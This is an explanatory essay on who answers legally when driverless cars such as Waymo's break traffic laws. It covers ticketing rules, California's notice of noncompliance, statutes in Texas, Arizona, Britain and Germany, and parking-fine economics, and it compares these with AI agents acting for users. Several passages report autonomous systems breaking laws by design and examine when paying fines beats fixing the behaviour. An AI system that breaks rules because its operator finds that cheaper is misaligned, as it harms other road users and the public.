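# Who answers when an autonomous system breaks the law for its user

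## Why police could not ticket a car with no driver

In a driverless vehicle, an automated driving system (the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on) has control, and no human sits at the wheel or stands ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 3,000 vehicles and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. Driverless vehicles sometimes break traffic laws, which took shape when every car had a driver. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person by browsing, buying or sending messages, raise a similar problem because they can break other laws. In both cases, the authorities have to work out which person or company answers for what the machine did.

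One night in late September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that they could not ticket because it had no driver. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for drunk drivers when they saw the car make a U-turn at an intersection with a no-U-turn sign. They put their lights on, and the car pulled over. As the sergeant's partner walked up, the window rolled down and a very apologetic Waymo operator promised through a speaker to look into it.

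The officers did not write a ticket. "Our citation books don't have a box for 'robot,'" the department explained in a release (The Sacramento Bee, *Driverless Car Makes Illegal U-Turn in Front of Calif. Police Officers*, 2025). Newsday (2025) reported that the department's post about the stop drew more than 500 comments, many from people angry that the company had got away with it. The car seems to have had no passenger either, judging by the headline of KGO-TV's *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025).

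### Moving and parking violations

An illegal U-turn is a moving violation, a traffic offence that someone commits while driving. Police did not publicly name the section they had in mind, but California's rule on U-turns at traffic signals begins "No driver shall make a U-turn" (Public.Law, *CA Veh Code Section 22100.5*).

The ticketing procedure also requires a person. A California traffic ticket is formally a notice to appear in court, and under the section reproduced by FindLaw, the officer fills in the name and address of the person stopped. Under *Vehicle Code section 40504*, as published by Public.Law, that person then signs a promise to appear and may have to add a thumbprint if they have no satisfactory identification. Red-light cameras work with no officer present, and their notices are mailed to the registered owner's address, but these notices must also name a person, according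 to the text at FindLaw.

A company can count as a "person" in law, so the word alone might not have stopped a determined officer from writing a ticket. The penalties are a bigger obstacle. A moving violation goes on the driver's licence, according to a spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), and it brings points that raise insurance rates and can lead to suspension. An analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Transportation, *AB 1777* (2024), found it unclear how a point would apply to a driverless car. Jasperson (2024), writing for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, objected to a bill that would have sent companies' tickets to traffic court, because courts can respond to a driver's unpaid fine with licence suspension or wage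 garnishment, and neither clearly works on a manufacturer. The council dropped its opposition after legislators removed the courts from the process, and since July 2026 an officer can instead send the DMV a notice of noncompliance.

NBC Bay Area found in 2023 that San Francisco's police chief had told his officers they could not issue a moving citation to a car in driverless mode. Texas had already avoided this problem in 2017 by rewriting its law to treat the owner as the operator.

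Police can issue a parking ticket without identifying a driver. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 40200*, a parking violation carries a civil penalty, and the registered owner is jointly liable for it with whoever was driving or renting the car. An officer needs only a number plate and somewhere to leave the ticket. Waymo's vehicles received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. With no driver to remove it, a ticket can stay on the car. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, described a Waymo driving through the city with a parking ticket still stuck to its windshield.

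### Who controls what during a ride

At least five parties have some connection to a robotaxi ride, though one company often fills several of the roles.

The passenger picks the destination but does none of the driving. Passengers still control their own conduct in the cabin, though Waymo can stop the car. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that the company disabled a car and alerted the police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it.

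The permit holder is the company that a state allows to test or run driverless vehicles. California's rules call it the manufacturer, even if another company built the car, as Jaguar did for many Waymos. The permit holder decides when and where to send its fleet, within the limits of the permit, and certifies to the DMV that its vehicles can follow the rules of the road. The developer builds the automated driving system. It shapes how the car drives before the ride, through training, testing and software updates, but its staff don't decide individual turns. Waymo is both developer and permit holder. The vehicle's owner may be the same company or a separate one. Owning the car gives no control over how it drives, but the owner receives the parking fines because the car is registered in its name.

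Remote assistants are harder to classify. They are employees or contractors who help from a distance when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants answer specific requests from the car with advice that the system can use or reject. About 70 are on duty at a time, or one for every 43 vehicles if the whole fleet were out, so they cannot be watching every car. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The trucking company Aurora allows even less. Interiano (2026) told the Senate in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's system does not permit remote steering, braking or acceleration.

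Tesla allows more, letting its remote staff take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), accepted that remote assistants perform none of the real-time driving task. That is probably right about who steers, but outsiders can't tell how much a car's behaviour depends on the assistants' advice without the companies' figures.

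### Punishment, damages and sanctions

"Answering" for a violation can mean being punished for a crime, paying damages to a victim or losing a regulator's permission to operate. One incident can lead to all three, and they fall on different parties.

The state imposes criminal punishment through a prosecution, and the punishment can be a fine, a criminal record or prison. For most crimes, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused intended the act, knew what they were doing or took a reckless risk. Minor traffic offences usually carry strict liability instead, which means that fault doesn't have to be proved, so a driver who missed the sign is as guilty as one who ignored it. California still handles these offences in what Jasperson called a "criminal law-based system", with court dates and consequences for failing to turn up. A court can fine a company but can't jail it, and it can do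 neither to software. For anything more serious than a traffic ticket, then, a prosecutor needs a person, or a company acting through people, who made a blameworthy choice. With a driverless car, anyone who made such a choice may have done so months earlier in an office.

Someone who suffers a loss can sue for civil damages, which the court orders the responsible party to pay. The claim might rest on carelessness, a product defect, or vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work. The person suing doesn't have to show that the machine had a mind, but does have to show a loss, which rules out most traffic violations. The car that made the San Bruno U-turn hit nobody, so nobody had grounds to sue.

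Regulators impose sanctions through permission to operate. An agency that issued a permit can narrow, suspend or revoke it, and the federal vehicle safety regulator can seek a recall, which may require only a software update. Regulators don't have to wait for an injury, and they usually care less about who was to blame than about what the fleet will do next. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways after trouble in construction zones, as KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The threat of losing permission is serious, but only for companies that need it to operate.

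### The same parties around an AI agent

When a user asks an AI agent to book a flight, the agent opens the airline's website, compares fares, fills in the form and pays. The user is in roughly the passenger's position. The deployer, which offers or runs the product, resembles the permit holder. The developer, which builds the underlying AI model, corresponds to the developer of the driving system. One company may be both deployer and developer, as Waymo is. But a travel firm can build its booking agent on a model rented from an AI laboratory, in which case each company determines part of how the agent behaves.

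The comparison between robotaxis and agents is inexact in places. A robotaxi passenger does little more than choose a destination, whereas an agent's user gives instructions in ordinary language and can ask for nearly anything. Users also tend to lend the agent their own accounts and payment cards, so the business it deals with may see only the user's name. A user therefore looks much more like a principal, the legal term for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, than a passenger does. Agents also have no standard counterpart to the remote assistant, though some pause and ask the user to approve a purchase, which gives the user part of that job. An agent has no number plate, and its deployer generally needs no permit to release it, so the two methods that do reach a robotaxi company, the parking ticket and the permit, can't readily be applied to agents.

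### Error, design and request

Who should answer for a violation also depends on why it happened. The system may have misread the situation, the company may have chosen the behaviour, or the user may have asked for it.

A Waymo broke the law by mistake when it passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. According to Senator Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents, found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if a user asked it for a free photograph to put on a flyer. If the agent misread the licence page and published a picture the user had no right to use, the photographer would lose a fee even though nobody intended the infringement.

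Violations by design are different because somebody intended them. Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", its product director Chris Ludwick told Bindley, because overly passive cars were disrupting traffic. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic, and a human driver would go round. Waymos now do that too. The choice is sensible, but it means a company has decided which traffic rule its whole fleet will break. The equivalent for an agent would be a sales tool that its deployer sets up to phone every number on a list without checking the national do-not-call register.

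It is difficult to tell from outside a company whether its cars break a rule by mistake or by choice. Of the 83 parking citations that Waymo's cars had received in Austin, 64 involved tow-away zones. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* interprets this as one software mistake repeated across the fleet. That may be right, but a company that had decided to accept the fines would leave the same pattern in the city's records.

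Passengers rarely ask a robotaxi to break the law, because they have few ways to ask it for anything. The nearest case is a rider who wants to get out where stopping is illegal. Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that most of its parking violations come after it drops someone off, and that a car will typically stop in a restricted zone if the only alternative is a busy road or a spot far from the rider's destination. The rider chooses the destination, but the company has decided beforehand what the car will do to get there, so the violation is partly a result of the car's design. A request to an AI agent can be much more explicit. A user might tell one to buy twenty concert tickets through invented accounts to get around the seller's limit of four. Federal law has prohibited this since 2016.

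It isn't clear how to classify the San Bruno U-turn. There was apparently no passenger aboard to request it. The police called it a "glitch", which would make it an error, but it happened while Waymo was deliberately making its cars more assertive, and Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents. It could easily be some of each, since a company can choose a bolder driving style without wanting every illegal turn that results. Jasperson's letter to the legislature was more definite. It stated that infractions by autonomous vehicles "occur due to the vehicles malfunctioning", and that the remedy was to alert the manufacturer quickly. That makes sense for a missed sign. But if a car crosses a double yellow line because its developer taught it to, it is working as intended, and the company already knows what an alert would tell it.

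## Whom the law treats as the driver

A rule that begins "No driver shall" applies to a driverless vehicle only if the law counts someone or something as its driver. Legislatures and regulators have therefore had to choose a legal operator, the person or company that the law treats as driving regardless of who or what controls the vehicle. Their choices differ, and Texas has already replaced its original choice.

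### The software as driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal design standards for new vehicles, while the states write the traffic laws. In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, asked the agency how its standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and no occupant of Google's car could steer it. Google suggested NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, apply it to the driving system, or consider the left front seat the driver's position.

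NHTSA's *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016) accepted that the driving system was the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

Under NHTSA's reading of the law, Google would still need an exemption or a new rule. One standard requires a foot-operated brake, and the agency pointed out that the system had "neither feet nor hands". NHTSA also limited its reading to the facts in Google's letter and warned that it might change or revoke that reading.

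Since then NHTSA has been removing requirements that make sense only for a human driver, one standard at a time. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2026) proposed dropping the gear display from cars without manual controls, since nobody inside could select the wrong gear. NHTSA took longer to propose dropping the brake pedal requirement. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) reported that proposal in June 2026, more than ten years after the letter to Google.

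The 2016 letter did not name anyone to punish. It did not need to, because manufacturers already certify their own vehicles under federal law and are responsible for defects. The "driver" in a design standard is therefore mostly a reference point for where to put a switch or a warning light. In traffic law the driver is also the person who gets the ticket, so a legislature that calls the software the driver still has to name someone who can pay it.

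### Texas and Arizona

Texas's 2017 law, *§ 545.453. Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whether or not the owner was in the car, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws. The rule suits a robotaxi company that owns the car, computer and software, but it is awkward for a private buyer, who may own the car and its computer and have only a licence to use the software.

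The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced the rule that treated the owner as the driver. Now "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle" whenever it is switched on. A separate subsection directs any citation to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, to the authorisation holder.

Companies need that authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Individually owned vehicles in personal use don't need it, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A robotaxi's ticket therefore goes to a company that can probably change how the car drives, while the ticket for a family's driverless car would go to the family, who can't change how it drives.

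Arizona also treats the software as the driver. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the engaged system is "considered the driver or operator" when officials assess compliance with traffic law. But before a car can run without a human driver, someone has to file a written statement with the state's transport department acknowledging that the car can obey traffic law and that the person filing "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the car doesn't.

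In effect, the company volunteers to receive the car's tickets when it signs the Arizona filing. The filer does not have to own the car or control its software, so a subsidiary with little money could sign, as long as the car had the insurance the state requires. Arizona's wording is also looser, because it uses "may" where Texas uses "shall". In Texas it is settled who receives any ticket an officer decides to write, while Arizona's wording leaves room to argue that someone else, such as the owner, could receive it instead.

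Arizona left people with the duties that software can't perform. If a driverless car hits an unattended vehicle, the driverless car's owner must find the other owner or leave a note, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The same bill allowed police to cite an adult travelling with a child under restraint rules.

### Who "engages" a car in California

The California Legislature's *CA Vehicle Code § 38750* defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The definition does not mention software or ownership. It dates from a 2012 law that, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), allowed testing by a driver under certain conditions. A test driver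 at the wheel is clearly the operator. When the seat is empty, the answer depends on what "causes" and "engage" mean, and the section does not define either word.

A passenger who presses "start ride" in a robotaxi starts a trip, which is different from switching on the technology, because the system had already driven the car to the kerb. The passenger caused the car to drive off only in the very literal sense that it was standing still until they pressed the button.

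The California DMV's 2026 rules support the passenger. Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also apply to commercial services, a passenger may summon a car or enter a destination but "does not engage the technology". The rules aren't quite conclusive, because they define a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle, and someone could argue that pressing the button is such a role. A regulation also can't override the statute it implements. A court would still probably side with the passenger.

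The robotaxi company is a better candidate. Either an employee switched the system on at the depot or the company's scheduling software did. Since a company can be a "person", it can be what caused the technology to engage. An earlier draft by the California DMV would have made this harder by defining the operator as the "natural person" who did so. That could have meant a technician who turned the car on in the morning and did not know where it would go. The final deployment rules, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, do not define "operator", which leaves only the 2012 wording.

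The wording fits a private owner much better. Suppose a woman at home uses her phone to send her empty car to collect the shopping. She is the operator, because nobody is in the driver's seat and she alone set the car going. Yet if the car runs a red light in California, the notice of noncompliance goes to the manufacturer. It is unclear whether an officer could also write her an ordinary ticket. She would still need insurance, because the manufacturer's proof that it can pay damages "does not absolve any vehicle owner" of the duty to show their own.

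Remote assistants who only suggest a route are not operators, because the technology is already engaged when the car requests help and stays engaged. The DMV also excludes choosing destinations and waypoints from its definition of the driving task. Assistants are not operators even when their advice is bad, as it was when a Waymo passed the school bus, so the company would have to answer for the mistake.

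Restarting a stopped car is harder to classify. California requires companies to have a "remote human operator" who can immobilise a car or make it move as an emergency official directs, according to the text at FindLaw. If the system has shut down, whoever restarts it has arguably caused it to engage. The California DMV nearly accepted this view in its earlier rules for driverless testing. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt* described a remote operator as someone who "engages and monitors" the vehicle, which is nearly the statute's wording.

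The 2026 rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time. A remote Tesla employee who takes over the steering looks much like an ordinary driver, except that they are not in the car.

With enough interpretation, California's test usually identifies a driver. But it depends on who started the machine, which is a poor guide to who could have prevented the violation.

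### Britain and Germany

British law requires a company to be responsible for each vehicle before the vehicle may drive itself. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State, in practice the transport minister, authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The authorisation lists each self-driving feature and specifies whether someone in the car must be able to take over.

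Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the standard for authorisation. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to do the job. Its name goes on a public register. The Act does not require it to be the software's developer, but a company with no power to change the software would struggle to show that it was competent.

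If nobody in the car is in charge, the journey also needs a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, which is roughly what a robotaxi company's control room does. One firm could presumably hold both positions.

Under the Act, officials imagine an individual in control of the vehicle rather than treating either company as the driver. If what the vehicle did would have been an offence by that individual, or would have made someone liable to a penalty charge, the vehicle has committed a "traffic infraction". Officials must also assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of this imaginary driver, which rules out offences that require intent or knowledge but not running a red light. The minister can then order the self-driving entity to prevent a repetition, make amends to other road users or pay a penalty.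 The advantage is that nobody has to claim that the software had a mind or that the company was driving.

Some cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but isn't driving while the self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", such as speeding. A driver who only supervises an assistance system gets no such protection.

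The immunity ends if the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out, unless the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of a response. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person chooses to walk away from the car. People who tamper with a car so that it will drive itself where it isn't authorised also lose the immunity. The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, so prosecutors could charge a drunk user-in-charge with being drunk, though not with the car's bad driving. Anyone who claims the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

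The rule for an owner who sends an empty car to collect the shopping is much stricter than California's. It is a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. Owners have a defence if they prove they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that these conditions were not met.

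Much of this may not have taken effect yet. The UK Parliament's official online text, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Part 1* (2024), marks the provisions that create both companies' legal roles and the sanctions against them as "Prospective", meaning not in force, though that copy is undated and ministers may have acted since. Permits for passenger services came first. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* says the permit regulations started on 15 May 2026. Most of the Act's provisions on those permits took effect the same day, but the section on civil sanctions for breaching the scheme did not, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. A user-in-charge can exist only in an authorised vehicle, so nobody can rely on the immunity until the minister authorises one.

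Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and doesn't have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or rejects. A German robotaxi stuck behind a delivery truck would therefore need the supervisor's approval to cross a solid line, whereas Waymo made that decision for its whole fleet in advance. The supervisor is not the driver, however. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must arrange the supervision and is strictly liable for injury and damage. For cars that still need a person behind the wheel, Germany takes nearly the opposite approach to Britain's, because whoever activates and uses the automated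 function is still legally the driver.

### The argument for naming one company

The British Act comes closest to a general principle, which is that the law should name one company before the car goes on the road and make it answer for the car's driving. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The software decides how the car drives, and one company controls the software.
2. That company can correct bad driving, and a single correction can reach every car that runs the software.
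3. The company can pay penalties and compensation, or the state can keep it off the road until it can.
4. If everyone knows the company's name beforehand, police and victims don't have to investigate several firms after each violation to find the right one.

If all four premises are true, it is hard to see whom else the law should choose. The first two are not true of the passenger or the depot technician. A private owner in Texas is easy to identify and may well be insured, but cannot rewrite the software. The person or company that files Arizona's statement is also easy to identify, but the statement does not guarantee that the filer has the control the first premise assumes. Britain checks competence and financial standing directly. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, which supports the third premise, at least for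 modest claims.

The first premise is the weakest, because several firms may share control. One company builds the car, another writes the software, a contractor supplies remote assistants and a fleet manager cleans the sensors. If a car misses a stop sign because the fleet manager left mud on a camera, punishing the developer seems unfair and might not get the camera cleaned.

The British Act deals with part of this by exempting the self-driving entity from sanctions if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the licensed operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement. "Wholly" makes this a strict test, so the entity can probably still be sanctioned if the software should have noticed the mud and stopped the car. The minister can also penalise the operator for its own failure. There is no similar exception for a carmaker, a parts supplier or a garage.

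Supporters of holding a single named company responsible can reply that the company could pay the penalty and then recover the money from whichever firm was at fault, under a contract signed beforehand. That is a good answer for large companies with lawyers, which can also use the contract to require clean cameras. It is less convincing if the mistake came from a small garage the developer has never dealt with.

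The other serious objection is that the rule makes everyone else less careful. An owner who is never penalised for the car's violations has less reason to replace worn tyres or install an update, and a person behind the wheel has less reason to look up from a film. Neither the British Act nor the American statutes measure how large this predicted effect would be. But Parliament evidently took it seriously, because most of the exceptions to the user-in-charge's immunity concern things a person can still control. A separate offence covers anyone who lets a car drive itself when its dangerous condition would have been obvious to a careful user.

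Those exceptions seem to me the right kind of answer, if an incomplete one.

These rules make the company responsible for how the car drives and the user responsible for how they treat the car. They give a private owner less protection if the company named as responsible goes out of business. General Motors had closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, by early 2025, and a developer that sold cars to the public could also fail. Under the British Act, a former self-driving entity stays liable for what happened while it held that role, but this doesn't provide the owner with future software updates. If no company held the role, the minister could suspend the car's authorisation, and an owner who knew of the suspension and still sent the car out empty would be committing a crime.

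## What a ticket or a notice does to a company

Making a company responsible for a car's driving achieves little if the company faces no consequences. California's notice of noncompliance carries no fine. Parking tickets do carry fines, and San Francisco has issued Waymo enough of them to give a rough idea of how a robotaxi company responds.

### How a notice reaches the DMV

AB 1777, the 2024 law that created the notice, grew out of complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. It was meant to give the California DMV more information for adjusting permits after repeated problems, according to Land Line's *California governor signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* (2024). The DMV then had to write detailed rules. Its memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), gives 1 July 2026 as the date officers could start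 issuing notices.

If the San Bruno officers saw the same U-turn today, they would pull the car over as before and talk to a Waymo employee through its speaker. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the final rules for commercial services, they would give their names and department and fill in Form OL 325, confirming that the automated driving system was on and recording the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. They would leave the form with the car's registration and insurance papers or hand it to a Waymo representative at the scene.

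If the officers could not stop the car, they would have 72 hours to send the notice to Waymo, with a copy to the DMV. Companies must now put an address in the plans they publish for emergency services, a change that the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* links to this situation.

Waymo would have 72 hours from receiving the notice to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officers had asked for priority review because the driving seemed to put someone at risk of injury. The statute behind the rule, the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, counts the time from when the officer issues the notice, but lets the DMV choose another deadline. The DMV's rule counts from receipt and does not define when a company receives a form that an officer has left in an empty car. Presumably the company receives it when the employee on the speaker hears about the notice, but a company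 could argue that it does so only when someone finds the form at the depot.

The DMV can then demand technical data, including the state of the car's sensors, its speed and acceleration, the system's braking and steering commands, camera footage marked with the objects the system was tracking, and audio and video of the stop. This could help show whether an illegal U-turn was an error or a design choice, which outsiders usually can't tell. The system probably made a mistake if it never registered the sign, but the company has more to explain if the system registered the sign and turned anyway.

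A single notice can also start a wider inquiry. The DMV may ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, which a human driver ticketed for a U-turn doesn't have to do. It may also ask which software version each car was running and what the company has done to prevent another incident.

After reviewing the incident, the DMV decides what, if anything, the company has to fix. Its spokesman Jonathan Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the department may restrict or suspend a permit if the company can't correct the problem or keeps repeating it. The company can dispute the notice, which under the statute creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

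### A form with no fine

The California DMV announced in April 2026 that police would be able "to cite AV companies for moving violations", in its press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That wording makes the notice sound more like a traffic ticket than it is. The California Assembly Transportation Committee pointed out in June that the rules specify no penalty for a notice and that it was unclear what the DMV would do with one.

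The committee also objected that police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The final rule does require one when the officer has not stopped the car, so the objection applies only after traffic stops. In those cases, the DMV depends on the company to report itself, and the committee found no clear way for police to check that it had.

The DMV warned in its memo that it may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if a notice arrives late. The officer who wrote the notice might well remember it, so a large company would be foolish to risk its permit to hide a U-turn. But the DMV can punish a company for withholding a notice only if it finds out that the officer issued one.

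Groveman had already said that the DMV sends notices to the company because the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". That explains why the company gets the notice, but not why there is no fine, since the DMV could send the company a fine too.

San Francisco was more worried that officers wouldn't bother to issue notices. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), asked the DMV in June 2025 to make a notice as easy to issue as a human driver's ticket, which has check boxes that suit a handheld device. It also asked how an officer should choose between a ticket and a notice when someone is in the driver's seat, since the system might have been on during the violation and off by the time the car stopped.

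The DMV revised its proposal, but in a second letter that December, SFMTA (2025) complained that the form still relied on a written narrative, which officers might have to return to the station to finish. If the car's papers were in a locked compartment, the officer would also need a remote assistant to open it. SFMTA feared "an unfunded burden that only appears to be a solution". The final rule still tells officers to leave the notice with the car's papers.

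As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have published a count of notices. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether robotaxis have been obeying the law since July or officers have not been issuing notices when they break it.

### What parking fines have done

Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco totaled $65,065 in 2024, or about $110 per ticket. The number of tickets has risen steeply since then, but the average fine has been only about $5 higher.

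Much of the increase came from having more cars on the road. Gazetteer SF reported that Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 in July 2026. Dividing the number of vehicles by the number of tickets a day gives roughly how many days each car goes between tickets, on average.

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per day | Bay Area fleet | Days between tickets for each car |
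|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 1.6 | not available | not available |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 11.4 | 800 (August) | 70 |
| 2026, to 19 July | 4,131 | 20.7 | 1,200 (July) | 58 |

Tickets per day rose by about 80% between 2025 and 2026, while the fleet grew by about 50%, so tickets per car rose by roughly 20%. The estimate is crude, because it compares one city's tickets with the whole Bay Area's fleet and uses the fleet's size in a single month of each year. Each car may also have made more stops because it gave more rides. The figures therefore don't show that Waymo's cars have become worse at parking. But if the fines were working well, each car should be getting fewer tickets, and there is no sign of that.

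Some of Waymo's parking problem in San Francisco looks easy to fix, because a few places account for many of the tickets. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street, and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street. Together, these make up about 15% of the tickets since January 2025. The most common violation was stopping in a space reserved for buses or certain other vehicles.

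Waymo told Electrek that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", works with the city's programme for fleets, and is always trying to improve. It has also blamed most of its parking violations on drop-offs where the legal alternatives are worse. That is plausible at Fisherman's Wharf, which is crowded and has little legal kerb space. The explanation is weaker after several hundred tickets at the same address, since the company could choose a different drop-off point.

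Austin's figures are much smaller. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* reports that Waymo's 83 tickets since it arrived there in 2024 total $9,325, or about $112 each. Waymo had paid $7,433 by mid-July 2026. The largest single fine was $519, for stopping in a space reserved for disabled drivers. Police also had one car towed after it partly blocked an active railway crossing. That probably cost Waymo more than a ticket would have, since a towed car can't carry passengers.

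Waymo's tickets in New York came from human drivers, who took over after the company's permits to test its system there expired at the end of March 2026. Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines* then followed eight of the cars and found 38 speed-camera tickets, one red-light ticket and four bus-lane tickets by July. Waymo replied that its partners had hired the drivers, and promised a review with the company that manages them to ensure "appropriate action".

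Those tickets were issued against Waymo's number plates, as its parking tickets are, but a manager can discipline or replace a driver who keeps speeding. When the software keeps stopping in a bus bay, somebody has to decide that changing it is worth the engineers' time.

### When a fine is worth avoiding

A simple sum shows when fines alone should persuade a company to make the change. Suppose that:

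- a violation will happen *n* times if the company does nothing,
- officers catch it with probability *p* each time,
- each ticket costs *F*,
- the company gains *b* from each violation, perhaps because the passenger gets out at the door and the car can leave sooner,
- a software fix costs *C* and stops the violation completely.

Each violation costs the company *pF* in fines on average and brings in *b*, so preventing one saves *pF* − *b*. Preventing all of them saves *n* times as much. The fix pays for itself only if

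*n*(*pF* − *b*) > *C*.

The 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street cost roughly $66,000 at the average fine. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many illegal stops its cars made there, so *p* is unknown. If officers ticketed one in ten, the cars made 5,770 illegal stops, each costing Waymo $11.50 on average. If each illegal stop was worth $2 to the company, preventing them all would have saved it about $55,000. That should be enough to pay for moving a drop-off point on a map.

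If officers had caught only one in a hundred illegal stops, there would have been 57,700 of them, about a hundred a day, and each would have cost Waymo $1.15 in fines. If each stop was worth $2 to the company, it would have come out about $49,000 ahead by continuing to stop illegally and paying the fines. The city would have recorded the same 577 tickets and $66,000 in fines in both cases.

Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". He is right about a single ticket, and a small enough bill may never reach anyone senior. But whether a company saves money by fixing a violation depends on whether the violation costs more than it brings in, not on how rich the company is.

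Fleet size matters more, because doubling the number of cars roughly doubles *n* while the cost of writing the fix stays about the same. As the fleet grows, the company has more reason to fix the problem if *pF* is larger than *b*, but the violation becomes more profitable if *pF* is smaller.

A city that wants the first result can raise the fine or catch more violations. In the example, Austin's $519 penalty would be enough even if officers caught only one stop in a hundred, because the average penalty would be $5.19 per stop against a gain of $2. Catching more violations may be easier with robotaxis than with human drivers, because the cars record much of what they do. The California Legislature's 2024 bill, *CA AB3061*, would have required companies to report their own cars' traffic violations to the DMV, which would have published the reports. Its fines were for breaking the reporting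 rules, not the traffic laws. The SFMTA proposed a more modest version in which companies would report every ticket from a speed or red-light camera. The DMV's final rules have sections on reporting collisions, stranded vehicles and mileage, but none on camera tickets.

For a moving violation in California, *F* is zero. The left side of the sum becomes −*nb*, so the company can justify a fix only if the violation already hurts it, for example by annoying a passenger. Texas and Arizona let police send the responsible company an ordinary traffic citation, so *F* is above zero there, though the other terms still matter.

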